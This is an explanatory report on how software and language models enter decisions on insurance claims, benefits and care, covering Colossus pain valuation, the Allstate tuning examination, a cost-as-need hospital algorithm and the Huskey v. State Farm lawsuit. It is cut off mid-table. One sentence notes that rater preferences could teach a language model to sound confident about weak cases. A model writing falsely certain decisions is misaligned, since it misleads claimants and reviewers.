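# Values and human judgement in AI-assisted decisions on claims, benefits and care

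## What a claims decision involves and what it would mean for a machine to judge

A claim is a request for money, care or a benefit that the claimant says a policy or law entitles them to. Insurers, benefit agencies and courts decide claims in very large numbers. An adverse decision is one that denies, reduces, delays or ends what the person claimed. The adjusters, caseworkers, doctors and judges who check or decide claims ("reviewers" in this report) have handed parts of the job to software for decades. That software began with formulas and now includes large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which can process a whole case file and draft the decision letter.

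Much of this work is clerical, but a reviewer may also have to decide whether a treatment was necessary, how much to compensate someone for a year of back pain, or whether someone who missed a deadline deserves leniency. These are evaluative judgements, which concern what is fair, reasonable, necessary or deserved rather than findings of fact. Whether a machine can make them, and whether it should be allowed to, depends largely on what "make them" means. This is easier to see by working through one claim in full.

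### One claim, step by step

Suppose a railway worker in California slips on oil that a yard crew left on a walkway, injures her back and is off work for thirty weeks. She wants compensation for her lost wages, medical bills and pain. Most injured workers in the United States go through workers' compensation, which replaces part of their wages and generally pays nothing for pain itself. Railway workers instead sue their employer under the Federal Employers' Liability Act, and can claim for both lost wages and pain.

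Someone first has to establish the facts, such as whether the oil was there, whether anyone had reported it, and whether the fall caused the damage on the scan or the damage was older. Her surgeon and the railway's doctor may disagree about the cause. Outside the criminal law, the usual standard is the balance of probabilities, under which whatever is more likely than not counts as a fact. Social Security Scotland's *The balance of probabilities* explains this standard to the agency's benefit staff. Staff start from a position of trust, and where two pieces of information conflict, they consider the value of each and decide which is more likely to be accurate. That takes judgement too, but the question of what happened has a right answer even if nobody can recover it.

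The reviewer then works out which law or policy governs the case and what it requires. In this case, the railway must pay if its negligence played a part in the injury. Benefit agencies keep this step separate from establishing the facts. In Social Security Scotland's *Principles of Decision Making for Adult Disability Payment*, a case manager might accept as fact that a person has a physical disability, and then use the facts to decide which "descriptor" applies (an official description of what someone can and cannot do).

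Rules contain open terms, words that must be applied without a conclusive definition. Under California's Civil Code, damages "must, in all cases, be reasonable", as a judge notes in Advocate Magazine's *A judge's perspective on personal-injury damages*, and past medical expenses must be reasonable too. The *Tax Credits Technical Manual* of HMRC, Britain's tax authority, acknowledges that the law does not define "reasonable" and refers staff to the "man on the Clapham omnibus", an imaginary ordinary person who is reasonably educated and intelligent but not a specialist.

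"Medically necessary" plays the same role in health insurance. If the surgeon proposes to fuse two of her vertebrae, her health insurer may require prior authorization (approval before treatment) and refuse it because it decides she does not need the operation. Two competent doctors can agree on every fact about her spine and still disagree about whether she needs it, because the answer depends partly on how much pain a person should have to put up with before surgery is worth its risks.

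Someone then has to value the loss. California's courts ask juries to state two categories of damages separately, which the Judicial Council of California's *Economic and Noneconomic Damages* (2025) calls economic and noneconomic. Lost wages are economic and pain is noneconomic. For pain, the Council's model instruction, *Physical Pain, Mental Suffering, and Emotional Distress* (2025), says that "No fixed standard exists for deciding the amount". Jurors use their judgement, the evidence and their common sense. In *Beagle v. Vasold* (1966), as quoted in a later ruling on the legal research site Alexi, the California Supreme Court said that putting pain into dollars is "only an arbitrary allowance, and not a process of measurement". Yet the Council's instruction for railway cases, *Introduction to Damages for Personal Injury* (2025), also forbids jurors to speculate or guess.

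Some invented figures show which parts of an award depend on judgement. Thirty weeks of lost wages at $1,400 a week come to $42,000, and her medical bills are $18,000. The jury values her pain at $90,000, for a total of $150,000, then decides that she was 20 percent to blame because she was looking at her phone, which reduces the award to $120,000. Payroll records and invoices establish the wages and medical bills, but the jury has to judge the $90,000 and the 20 percent for itself. Another jury that heard the same evidence could just as legitimately choose $60,000 and 10 percent, and she would get $108,000.

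Discretion is the authority to choose among several lawful outcomes based on the individual case. It overlaps with valuing pain, since courts leave the amount largely to the jury, but it also covers other decisions. For example, the railway's adjuster may decide to pay part of the claim early because her family is short of money, but could also lawfully wait. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) instructs its decision makers to consider all the evidence and apply the law to the facts. Where the legislation gives them discretion, their judgement must be reasonable and unbiased.

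A duty to give reasons applies to all of these steps. Under Social Security Scotland's *Principles of decision making*, a decision based on a misunderstanding of the rules is not reasonable, even if someone who applied the rules correctly could have reached the same outcome. A claims decision therefore differs from a weather forecast, which only has to be accurate.

### Three kinds of system

The simplest software follows rules that people have written. One rule might be to reject a claim if the worker files suit more than three years after the injury, and another to multiply the weekly wage by the weeks lost. Every output can be traced to a rule that somebody wrote. Such a program cannot apply the word "reasonable" until somebody replaces it with a condition that a computer can check, such as "no more than 120 percent of the average charge in the county". Whoever writes that condition makes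 the evaluative judgement for every future claimant.

Developers build a predictive model by collecting old claims and their outcomes, then fitting a statistical model that gives a score or a figure for a new claim. A model trained on ten thousand back injuries, each with the claimant's age, job, diagnosis and settlement, might put the railway worker's claim at $115,000. That figure estimates what people with similar entries received, which may or may not have been enough. The model also uses only the fields its developers chose. If the worker has a disabled son she can no longer lift, and there is no field for that, it cannot affect the figure.

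A language model takes the file itself as text. Its developers train it on a huge amount of writing to predict what comes next, and then to follow instructions. If one of the doctor's letters mentions the son, that can now affect the result. The model can also write an explanation of its recommendation, which looks much more like what a reviewer does. But a reader cannot tell from the explanation alone whether it describes what led to the recommendation.

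Insurers and agencies often combine predictive models with written rules. A model may score each claim, and a rule may then send every claim above a certain score to an investigator.

### Three things "taking account of values" can mean

Someone who asks whether a system can take account of values may mean whether it can carry out a value choice that people have already made. For example, California's legislature has limited the noneconomic damages that a patient can recover from a health care provider. A program that applies the limit correctly carries out the legislature's judgement about patients and doctors without making its own. *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (Cave, Nyrup and colleagues, 2018) describes a machine that watches patients through a camera, estimates their blood sugar from the video, and offers insulin when the level reaches a threshold. Whoever chose that threshold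 made the ethical judgement. Estimating blood sugar from video is hard, but the machine's ethical problem is trivial according to the paper, because the machine only applies a single clear rule.

They may instead be asking whether the system can predict what people would judge. A model that estimated the railway worker's pain award at close to $90,000 would do this well. Success means agreeing with a particular group of people, so it matters whether that group is past juries, the insurer's own adjusters, or members of the public answering a survey. If past juries awarded too little for injuries like hers, a system that predicts their awards more accurately will repeat their error more closely. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar write in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations of language models' moral ability focus mainly on whether the models match human judgements.

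The most demanding meaning is that the system judges for reasons of its own. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas et al., 2026) distinguishes moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. In the railway worker's case, changing her surname should not alter a judgement about how much the injury has taken from her life. Adding the son to the file might properly alter it, and if it does, the reason should be what she has lost.

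This meaning has a weaker and a stronger version. Cave and colleagues count as ethical reasoning any processing of information that solves an ethical problem of some difficulty, even if the machine isn't conscious and doesn't understand what is at stake. They would include a care robot that learns from examples when protecting a patient's health should outweigh respecting the patient's refusal of medicine. Because the robot learns from cases and then goes beyond them, it also shows that the border between predicting and judging isn't sharp. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the stronger version, in which current language models lack moral competence if it belongs only to agents capable of evaluation, motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* takes a more favourable view, that the best models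 are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person. These two views are less opposed than they look, because skill in reasoning is different from concern for others.

A system can succeed in one of these senses and fail in the others, and the cases that follow test them separately. With its welfare fraud model, for example, Amsterdam tried to carry out a choice about fairness. Experiments on kidney allocation are about predicting people's judgements, and some of the tests on language models bear on whether a model judges for reasons.

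### Machine ethics and Moor's grades

The best-known classification in machine ethics, the study of how to build ethical machines, is the four grades of ethical agent that the Dartmouth philosopher James Moor set out in 2006. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, begins with ethical impact agents, whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. An example is a computerized watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, like a cash machine that must pay out the right amount. Explicit ethical agents can identify ethical information in a variety of situations, work out what should be done and resolve conflicts between principles. Full ethical agents also have consciousness, intentionality (roughly, thoughts that are about things) and free will, and the standard example is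 a normal adult human. Any claims software is at least an ethical impact agent, since its decisions can affect whether people are able to pay their rent. A program that applies a statutory limit on damages is an implicit ethical agent. Moor allowed that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree, which is useful when classifying language models. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, rejects the scale and argues that the "weaker" ethical agents are not agents at all.

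Moor proposed testing whether a machine decides well by either comparing its decisions with people's or asking it for justifications and assessing those. He preferred justifications, because people disagree too much about ethics for a machine's agreement with them to prove much. He also held that competence does not settle who should decide. A robot might be able to choose a woman's next meal well, but she would still be right to want to choose it herself. By contrast, he thought the human relief effort after Hurricane Katrina was so incompetent that a machine might have distributed help more fairly. Claims decisions also raise the question of answerability, which is the duty and the ability to give reasons to the person affected and to bear the consequences if the decision was wrong.

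### People in, on and out of the loop

Most organizations that use these systems keep a person somewhere in the process and call this having a "human in the loop". Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, trace this engineering phrase to military control systems of the 1950s, especially those for aiming missiles. Two engineers wrote in 1954 that a control system works best when the man in it has to do no more than a simple amplifier would. Engineers of the time did not think of the human mainly as a safeguard. Anderson and Fort count about ten meanings that the phrase has acquired since.

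For claims, a human is in the loop when a person must act before the system's output takes effect, so no denial letter goes out until a reviewer approves it. A human is on the loop when the letters go out automatically while a supervisor watches and can stop them. A human is out of the loop when nobody acts on the individual case. DiNapoli's study of military AI, *The End of the Loop* (2026), uses the terms in much the same general senses of direct involvement, oversight of an otherwise automated process, and absence. *Principles into Practice*, a military ethics guide, adds "after the loop", where people review what the system has already done, as in an appeal against a denied claim.

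These definitions are formal. The European Commission's expert group on AI, for example, defined "in the loop" in 2019 as the *capability* to intervene in every decision cycle, so a reviewer who could step in but never does would satisfy it. *Principles into Practice* warns that people who use the phrase often don't specify which loop they mean. A manager who sets the score for fraud investigations once a year is involved in the system but not in the railway worker's case. A required signature does not guarantee a real check. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) classifies the ways such arrangements fail, often for reasons outside the person's control.

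One way reviewers can fail is through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. A reviewer can make an error of commission, such as denying a claim on the system's advice despite having a surgeon's letter to the contrary in front of them. A reviewer can also make an error of omission, missing something they would have found by reading the file because the system didn't raise an alert.

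Developer bias is a skew in outcomes caused by the choices of the people who design, train or configure a system, whether or not they intended it. Suppose a developer wants to know how long a back injury should keep someone off work, and trains a model on how long past claimants stayed off. Days absent are a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing that matters. Workers who could not afford to stay at home went back early, still in pain, so the model predicts quick recoveries for people like them.

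## Colossus: software that puts a price on pain and suffering

Colossus is a program that helps insurers decide how much to offer people for pain and suffering, mostly after car accidents. It began in Australia in the 1980s, when a government-chartered insurer ran into financial trouble because its claim costs were growing by 14 percent a year, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Insider Tells How Some Insurance Companies Rig The System*. The insurer asked a software company for a system that would reduce its payments, and American insurers later licensed the system. CLM, an association for claims professionals, reported that nearly 25 percent of the top 100 insurers in the United States used it.

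*"Colossus" Personal Injury Software* (Harleston, 1999) described the program to Connecticut's legislators as artificial intelligence. People wrote the program's rules, and it does not learn from data in the way that term now suggests. The insurer decides how many dollars the result is worth.

### From medical records to a range of dollars

Before software like Colossus, some insurers valued pain by "round-tabling". Their most experienced staff met to discuss an injury, looked at settlements and jury verdicts in similar cases, and put a figure on the pain. Plitt (2013), in *When Using Colossus Independent Judgment Is a Must*, describes Colossus as an attempt to recreate this process electronically.

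The adjuster starts with the claimant's medical records and picks the injuries from about 600 profiles. She then enters the treatment, including visits to each kind of doctor, medication, scans, hospital stays and physical therapy. To record effects on daily life, she enters pain, restricted movement and permanent impairment, which a doctor expresses as a percentage. She also chooses a code for the final prognosis. Romano and Hunter (2012), in *Low Ball*, a report for the Consumer Federation of America, call this choice critical because "complaint, future treatment" produces a higher figure than "no complaint (resolved)". Romano had been the top Colossus expert at Allstate, one of the country's largest car insurers.

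About 10,000 rules turn these entries into "trauma severity points", which run from zero to hundreds of thousands for the most serious injuries. A curve then converts the points into a dollar range, with the bottom usually 20 percent below the top. This calculation covers only general damages, the insurers' term for pain and other noneconomic losses. The adjuster enters medical bills, lost wages and any share of the blame by hand, and the program adds or subtracts them.

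Insurers set the curve through a process called tuning. When an insurer first installs Colossus, its experienced adjusters agree on values for a set of hypothetical claims. The insurer then runs a sample of its settled claims through the program and compares the recommendations with what it paid. It later re-tunes the program periodically using recent settlements. Allstate did so every 12 to 18 months. It had 119 tuning regions because similar injuries settle for different amounts in different places.

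If an insurer tunes Colossus exactly to past settlements, the software predicts what the insurer would have paid anyway. Those settlements are a proxy the insurer chose for what the pain was worth, and they also depend on how urgently the claimant needed money and whether she had a lawyer.

### One setting, every offer

Suppose an insurer's curve is a straight line at $20 a point, which keeps the arithmetic simple, although real curves can bend. The insurer then lowers the value to $16 a point.

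| Invented claim | Severity points | Pain at $20 a point | Pain at $16 a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruised ribs | 300 | $6,000 | $4,800 |
| Whiplash with months of treatment | 1,000 | $20,000 | $16,000 |
| Damaged disc with surgery | 4,000 | $80,000 | $64,000 |
| Total | 5,300 | $106,000 | $84,800 |

Every figure for pain has fallen by 20 percent, although nobody has reread a medical record or changed a rule about injuries. If the whiplash claimant also has $10,000 in bills and lost wages and was 10 percent to blame, the top offer for her whole claim falls from $27,000 to $23,400. She can't detect the change from her own file, because her injuries and points haven't changed.

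Insurers track the setting with the payment rate, the amount they paid on a group of claims divided by the amount Colossus recommended. If the three claims had settled for $106,000, the lower setting would give a payment rate of 1.25. Romano and Hunter use the same ratio to explain how an insurer can cut its recommendations by a fifth.

Re-tuning doesn't necessarily undo the cut. If adjusters start settling at the new figures, settlements and recommendations in the next sample will both be $84,800, so the payment rate will be 1.00 and the tuning will look perfect. The Consumer Federation of America (2014) made this objection in a letter to insurance regulators. It argued that tuning is cumulative and that only a fresh installation would remove old errors. It added that the software doesn't adjust for inflation, so a region that wasn't re-tuned for years would value new injuries at old prices.

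The figures could even fall with each update. If adjusters treat the top of the range as a ceiling and settle, on average, 5 percent below it, and the insurer lowers the curve to match each time, $20 a point becomes about $15.50 after five rounds. Claimants who hold out for more push the figures up, so the decline isn't inevitable, but a payment rate near 1.00 is weak evidence that the payments are fair.

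### The Allstate examination

In March 2009, insurance regulators from Florida, Illinois, Iowa and New York began examining how Allstate handled injury claims. This was the first multistate examination of a national insurer to focus on claims software. Steve Nachman of New York's insurance department told Hemenway (2010) that Colossus had been a "black box to regulators".

The examiners went through more than a million pages of documents, interviewed over forty current and former claims employees, and analyzed electronic data on nearly two million claims. The resulting agreement, which Idaho adopted in its Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2010), contains most of what the public knows about Allstate's tuning.

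The examiners mainly criticized Allstate for having no consistent criteria for choosing which past claims to use in the tuning, and no uniform method for deciding how many to use in each region. ProgramBusiness' *Allstate Agrees to Pay $10M to States in Claims Handling Settlement* reported that they found "too much subjectivity" in the selection. According to Nachman, the tuning did not always account for regional differences or reflect recently settled claims. But the regulators found no evidence of impropriety in any particular selection, and they "did not identify institutional issues involving underpayment of claims".

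The strength of that last finding depends on what the examiners reviewed. They had planned a third phase to review individual claim files, but the lead regulators decided it was unnecessary. The agreement therefore makes no finding about whether Allstate paid any particular claim correctly. An examiner can see from the data that an adjuster entered "resolved", but needs the medical records to see that the claimant was still in treatment.

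Allstate agreed to pay $10 million and admitted no fault. None of the money went to claimants. The four lead states received $50,000 each for their expenses, and the remaining $9.8 million went to the participating states, mainly to train examiners in how insurers use such software. Insurance Journal (2010) reported that 45 states took part in the settlement.

Allstate also had to tell claimants that it might use Colossus on their claims, and to follow and audit written procedures for tuning the software. It could not require adjusters to base settlements solely on the program's figure, or reward them for settling above or below it. The new tuning procedure sets a target payment rate of 1.00 and generally calls for an adjustment when the rate falls outside 0.98 to 1.02, but an Allstate manager makes the final decision.

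Under the procedure, staff must also look closely at claims that settled for at least 50 percent more or less than Colossus recommended. They may remove such a claim from the sample only if a factor that Colossus leaves out had a large influence on the payment. This makes statistical sense, since an unusual claim would distort the curve for ordinary ones. But the factor then has no effect on the recommendations for later claimants, even if it was a good reason to pay more.

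### The case that insurers bought it to pay less

Romano and Hunter think the examination missed the main issue. They draw on documents from *Hensley v. Computer Sciences Corporation*, a class action against insurers and software vendors that settled in 2009. The director of Colossus services at Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC), which sold the software, testified that "you can set tuning to potentially achieve that 15 percent savings". In a 1996 tuning manual, CSC told insurers to base the tuning decision partly on "desired projected savings". In one presentation, CSC put average savings at 19.8 percent. According to an Allstate memo, Colossus "was tuned about 20% less" than the average in the company's regions.

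A guide for CSC's consultants suggested "consistency" or "benefit" as vaguer substitutes for "savings". In a 2005 email, a CSC employee doubted that clients had spent millions on the program "just to get consistent".

Savings do not by themselves prove underpayment. Allstate redesigned its claims process because its payments on injury claims were rising faster than inflation, medical prices and payments in the rest of the industry. If its adjusters had been paying too much, correcting this would also have saved money. But an insurer that believed this would need to identify which claims it had overpaid and by how much. The Allstate memo describes a reduction of about 20 percent from the regions' average, and a uniform cut also underpays people whose claims would previously have been paid correctly. Romano and Hunter now work for the claimants' side and chose their quotations from millions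 of pages, but it is hard to find an innocent explanation for the manual and the testimony.

Insurers can also lower offers without changing the curve. Romano and Hunter describe insurers that trained adjusters to look for signs that a damaged disc was compressing the spine, and to enter a less serious soft-tissue injury if the scan report did not mention them. Other insurers prohibited adjusters from entering likely future treatment. Insurers could influence the severity points too, because they discussed changes to injury codes and severity values with CSC at an annual meeting.

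Adjusters sometimes skewed their entries in the claimant's favour. The Insurance Services Office, which sold a rival program, wrote in a sales paper that savings from Colossus fell from about 20 percent to between 1 and 7 percent as adjusters learned which answers produced the figure they wanted. Some boasted that they could "outsmart Colossus". To prevent this, the rival program recorded every attempt and alerted a supervisor. The Insurance Services Office had reason to exaggerate the problem because it was selling a replacement, but its account is plausible, and it shows adjusters exercising judgement that the software was supposed to have standardized.

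Another objection is that Colossus can't record everything relevant to a claim. It doesn't assess the credibility of witnesses or decide who caused the accident, and it records someone's pain only through the menu options available to the adjuster. In its 2014 letter, the Consumer Federation of America argued that even an unbiased Colossus should not be used, because each person experiences pain differently and nobody's compensation should depend on what strangers received. That argument would also count against experienced adjusters, who reason from earlier cases too. It is more defensible to demand that adjusters be free to depart from the program's figure when they find a reason in the file. At Allstate, a senior employee set the negotiating range after considering the program's value, and over 90 percent of Colossus claims settled within that range. That percentage doesn't show how often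 the employee departed from Colossus.

### Testing the consistency argument

Insurers reply that Colossus treats similar injuries alike. Claims Journal (2005) reported that it "helps ensure consistent payouts on similar bodily injury claims" by making settlements less subjective. Even Romano, quoted by Insurance Journal (2012), called consistency a legitimate goal. The argument depends on adjusters treating similar injuries differently without such software, and there is good evidence that they can.

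Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2023), in *Noise*, distinguish bias, which is error in a consistent direction, from noise, which is unwanted scatter among judgements that ought to agree. A "noise audit" measures the scatter by giving several professionals in one organization the same cases. Two of the three researchers ran one at an insurance company, where employees independently put a dollar value on identical files. The audit covered underwriters, who set the price of a policy, and claims adjusters as separate groups. The researchers measured disagreement by taking pairs of employees and dividing the difference between their two figures by the average of the two.

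*How noisy is your company?* (strategy+business, 2021) reports a median difference of 55 percent for underwriters and 43 percent for claims adjusters. It also reports that 828 executives from various industries, asked how much variation they expected in expert judgements, gave a median answer of 10 percent. In an earlier interview, reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman recalled the figure for claims staff as about 58 percent. Even the lower figure is large. If one adjuster values a claim at $40,000 and another at $62,000, the gap is 43 percent of their average, and how much of that $22,000 the claimant gets depends on which adjuster handles her file.

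This supports the insurers' premise, at least for one company, but it doesn't show that Colossus solves the problem. The program gives the same result for the same entries, yet two adjusters reading the same scan can choose different injury codes, and the rules don't correct for that disagreement. A direct test would be to have twenty adjusters each run the same medical file through Colossus and compare the results. The regulators' account of their work at Allstate includes no such test. They did find uneven tuning across regions, which is itself an inconsistency and so counts against the consistency argument.

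An insurer can also reduce noise without a program like Colossus. Kahneman said in the same interview that averaging the estimates of twelve underwriters would eliminate noise and leave only bias. Google has at least four people assess each job candidate independently, which cuts the spread of errors by at least half. Round-tabling relied on a similar idea, although people who talk before they commit to a figure can influence one another. The drawback of using several people is that the insurer must pay them all to read every file.

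### Why a consistent error is still an error

Consistency matters because claimants don't choose their adjusters. If two people have the same injury and equally good evidence, it's unfair for one to receive half as much because her adjuster was in a bad mood or is habitually strict. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* gives a starker example from criminal courts, where the average sentence in one study was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by three and a half years. Software settings are also written down, so a lawyer can show a court the tuning manual. It would be much harder to prove that a thousand adjusters had each become slightly less generous.

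But noise is much easier to detect than bias. Kahneman and colleagues compare judgements to shots at a target. Someone looking at the back of the target, where the bullseye isn't visible, can see how scattered the shots are but not whether they are off-centre. Similarly, an insurer can show that Colossus is consistent even if nobody knows whether its figures are too low.

Detecting bias requires a standard from outside the program. Romano and Hunter propose jury verdicts, which they call the ultimate reflection of what a claim is worth, and they report that some insurers exclude verdicts from tuning to lower the recommendations. Verdicts are an imperfect standard, because the claims that reach trial are often unusual and juries can award different amounts for similar claims. Still, a sample of only an insurer's own settlements can't show that all of those settlements are low.

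Statisticians often measure accuracy by the average squared error, which equals the bias squared plus the noise squared (with noise measured as the standard deviation). For example, two offices might each handle a thousand identical claims that deserve $50,000 apiece. In the first, the adjusters' offers average $50,000, with a standard deviation of $10,000. In the second, software offers every claimant exactly $40,000. The average squared error is 100 million in both offices, so they are equally accurate by this measure, but the first pays out about $50 million and the second $40 million. The software removes the unfairness between claimants, but the insurer keeps about $10 million that they deserve.

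An insurer also has more reason to reduce noise than to correct a downward bias. Noise costs the insurer money when it leads to overpayment and can cause legal trouble when it leads to underpayment, while a downward bias in claims payments is profitable until somebody discovers it. I would therefore expect a company left to itself to reduce noise first, so consistent offers should give an outsider little reassurance that they aren't too low.

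### Injury valuation software in 2025 and 2026

Colossus still has competitors. Brauns Law, a firm that represents claimants, says most major insurers now use software to produce a settlement range, and lists Colossus, Claims Outcome Advisor, Injury Claims Evaluations and InjuryIQ as the most common programs. The list is undated and comes from a firm that opposes insurers, so it is better evidence of which programs claimants' lawyers expect to encounter than of how many insurers use each one in 2026.

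Newer products also automate the reading of medical records. Verisk's *AI-powered decision support for bodily injury claims* advertises Mavera DSS, which summarizes medical documents for the claims handler and turns unstructured records into "clear, structured insights". This could reduce differences in how adjusters code the same file. It could also introduce the same error across many claims, if the summaries regularly leave out a kind of complaint that a careful adjuster would have noticed. Even with better summaries, the insurer would still have to choose the dollar value per point.

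## Cost used as a measure of need: how developers' choices enter the outcome

Any insurer that uses Colossus knows that someone has to set the dollar value of a severity point. Other choices that shape a decision are harder to see, and the people who make them may not realize they are judging what anyone needs or deserves. In the best-known example, from American hospitals, software meant to find the sickest patients instead predicted which patients would cost the most.

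### Three sources of bias

In a 1996 classification that people still use, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum call a computer system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. This definition excludes random errors and consistent differences with a good reason, such as paying more for a broken spine than for a bruise. Kahneman and colleagues use "bias" more broadly, for any error in a consistent direction.

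Pre-existing bias comes from institutions, practices and attitudes outside the software. If adjusters spent twenty years offering less to immigrants, a model trained on their settlements can learn to do the same from clues such as a surname or the use of an interpreter.

Technical bias comes from technical constraints. An insurer's document-reading software might read typed hospital records well but handwritten notes from small rural clinics badly. Rural patients' files would then seem incomplete, and more of their claims would fail for lack of evidence.

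Emergent bias arises when people use a system in a particular setting. Suppose an agency designs an online form for working-age claimants and closes any claim left unfinished for a week. The rule may do little harm until the agency extends the form to people in their eighties, many of whom need a relative's help to finish it.

### The hospital algorithm

Many American health systems offer extra help to patients with complex needs and buy software to choose who receives it. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product. It gave each patient a risk score, which health systems used to find the people who most needed help, but the developers had built the software to predict the cost of a patient's care.

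Cost misrepresents need when equally sick people use different amounts of care, though it seems a sensible proxy because sick people generally use more. Suppose two patients have the same diabetes and the same failing kidneys. One sees a specialist every month, and his care costs $12,000 a year. The other can't get time off work and has no specialist nearby, so hers costs $7,000. A model that predicted both figures perfectly would still rank him far above her, and a program that accepted everyone above $10,000 would turn her away until she became much sicker than he is.

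The researchers looked for this pattern by comparing Black and white patients with the same score. If a score meant the same level of need for everyone, the two groups should have been about equally ill, but the Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Such signs are a better check than spending, because very high blood pressure is just as dangerous in someone whose care has cost little. The gap arose because unequal access to care led health systems to spend less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs.

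Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of the patients selected for extra care from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. They reported that the bias had cut the number of Black patients identified for this care by more than half.

The 46.5 percent would result from closing the gap completely, which a developer might not achieve by changing the target. The obvious replacement for cost, the number of illnesses in a patient's record, also understates the needs of people who rarely see a doctor, because doctors can only record illnesses in patients they see. It should still do much better than cost, because one visit is enough to put diabetes on the record, while the bills depend on every visit after that.

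Cost is also a convenient measure because health systems already hold billing data on nearly everyone, and it is the right thing to predict when a manager wants to know next year's spending. The mistake was to treat the prediction as a ranking of need. Friedman and Nissenbaum's categories overlap here, since unequal access to care existed before the software, while the harm came from using a forecast of spending to allocate care.

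The study came out in 2019, and its figures may not hold for later versions of the product. Plaintiffs have since made a similar argument against insurers. Alston & Bird's *Insurance Insights* (2026) describes several property insurance cases in which plaintiffs allege that claims software relied on proxies such as voices, names or credit scores, and so delayed the claims of elderly, disabled or Black policyholders.

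### Where a maker's values enter

The developers chose cost as the target, the quantity that a model estimates. A developer faces the same kind of choice when an insurer wants software that picks out storm damage claims for a fraud check. Few claims ever get a definite finding of fraud, so the developer may use "claims that the customer withdrew after questioning" as the target instead. Those claims would include some from honest customers who gave up, as well as some from customers who lied.

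The model also needs labels marking past claims as fraudulent or honest, and these depend on where investigators looked. Suppose two neighbourhoods each submitted 1,000 claims, and 50 in each were fraudulent. Investigators checked a random 40 percent of claims in the first and 20 percent in the second, and caught every fraud among them, 20 in the first and 10 in the second. If the developer labels all the unchecked claims honest, the first neighbourhood appears to have twice as much fraud, and the model will send even more checks there. Training only on the checked claims avoids the problem in this example, because 20 out of 400 and 10 out of 200 are both 5 percent. Real investigators don't choose claims at random, which makes the problem much harder to fix.

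A developer has to decide which past claims to include in the data. A model trained on ten years of claims from suburbs with new houses will learn little about old roofs, and it may flag an old roof's ordinary repair history as suspicious. The developer also chooses the features, which are the facts the model can use about each claim. Leaving out race doesn't prevent racial bias if a postcode or credit score carries much of the same information. But a postcode also helps to show whether hail fell on the house, so removing it discards evidence relevant to the claim.

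The model outputs a probability *p* that a claim is fraudulent, and someone must choose the threshold at which a claim is checked. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let *L* be the loss the insurer avoids by catching a fraud, and *H* the harm done by checking an honest claim. A check is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *H* / (*H* + *L*).

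If catching a fraud saves $10,000 and checking an honest claim costs $500 in staff time, the threshold for checking a claim is a fraud probability of 500 / 10,500, or about 5 percent. Of every 100 people checked at that score, 95 are honest. Suppose the delay also costs an honest customer $2,000 because rain keeps coming through her roof. Counting that harm raises the threshold to 2,500 / 12,500, or 20 percent. Everyone who scores between 5 and 20 percent is checked only because the insurer left out the customer's losses. A statistician can work out the formula, but deciding how much weight to give the customer's months with a leaking roof is a value judgement. Choosing among measures of fairness, which became the main difficulty in Amsterdam, is also a value judgement.

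With a language model, some of these choices are instructions written in ordinary sentences. An insurer might tell a model to "approve the treatment only if the file shows that it is necessary", or to "refuse the treatment only if the file shows that it is unnecessary". The instructions look similar, but they give opposite results when the file doesn't show whether the treatment is necessary. If that is true of 30 claims in 100, a model following the first instruction would refuse all 30, and a model following the second would approve them.

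The model's original developer has already made other choices by then. Developers commonly have people rate or compare a model's answers, then adjust the model to produce more of what the raters preferred. If raters prefer confident letters, the model could learn to sound certain about a weak case. An insurer that buys the model may never learn who the raters were or what the developer told them to reward.

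### Huskey v. State Farm

A federal court in Illinois is now hearing a case about software like that in the storm damage example. Huskey and Wynn are suing the insurer State Farm under the Fair Housing Act on behalf of Black homeowners. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* alleges that the company's automated screening puts Black customers' claims through more checks, but no court has found that it does.

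In a *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2023), Judge Virginia Kendall of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois summarized Jacqueline Huskey's and Riian Wynn's accounts of their State Farm claims. Hail damaged Huskey's roof in June 2021. She says she heard nothing for over a month, and that after almost four months State Farm agreed to pay only for damage inside the house. In March 2022 a storm tore the roof membrane off Wynn's townhome and the three next to it. She and a white neighbour, also a State Farm customer, filed claims on the same day for similar damage. Wynn says State Farm asked her for more documents, estimates and inspections, took about three months longer over her claim and covered less of her loss.

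The plaintiffs allege that since at least 2018 State Farm has used algorithms to predict fraud and to decide which claims to pay at once and which to examine further. They say that the algorithms use information that correlates with race or learn from biased housing and claims data, and that the extra checks then find more fraud among the people checked. Their legal theory is disparate impact, under which a policy can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, and they don't accuse State Farm of intending those effects.

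Their statistical evidence is a 2021 survey. According to NYU Law, the university's Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law ran it with the law firm Fairmark and the polling company YouGov. The center and Fairmark later helped bring the lawsuit, so they had an interest in the result. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Against State Farm Alleges Racial Discrimination in Claims Handling* (2022) reported that the survey covered 648 white and 151 Black policyholders in six Midwestern states.

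| What policyholders reported | White | Black | Probability of such a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Farm processed the claim within a month | 39% | 30% | Under 5% |
| State Farm asked for additional materials | 46% | 64% | Under 1% |
| Three or more interactions with staff | 49% | 58% | Under 10% |

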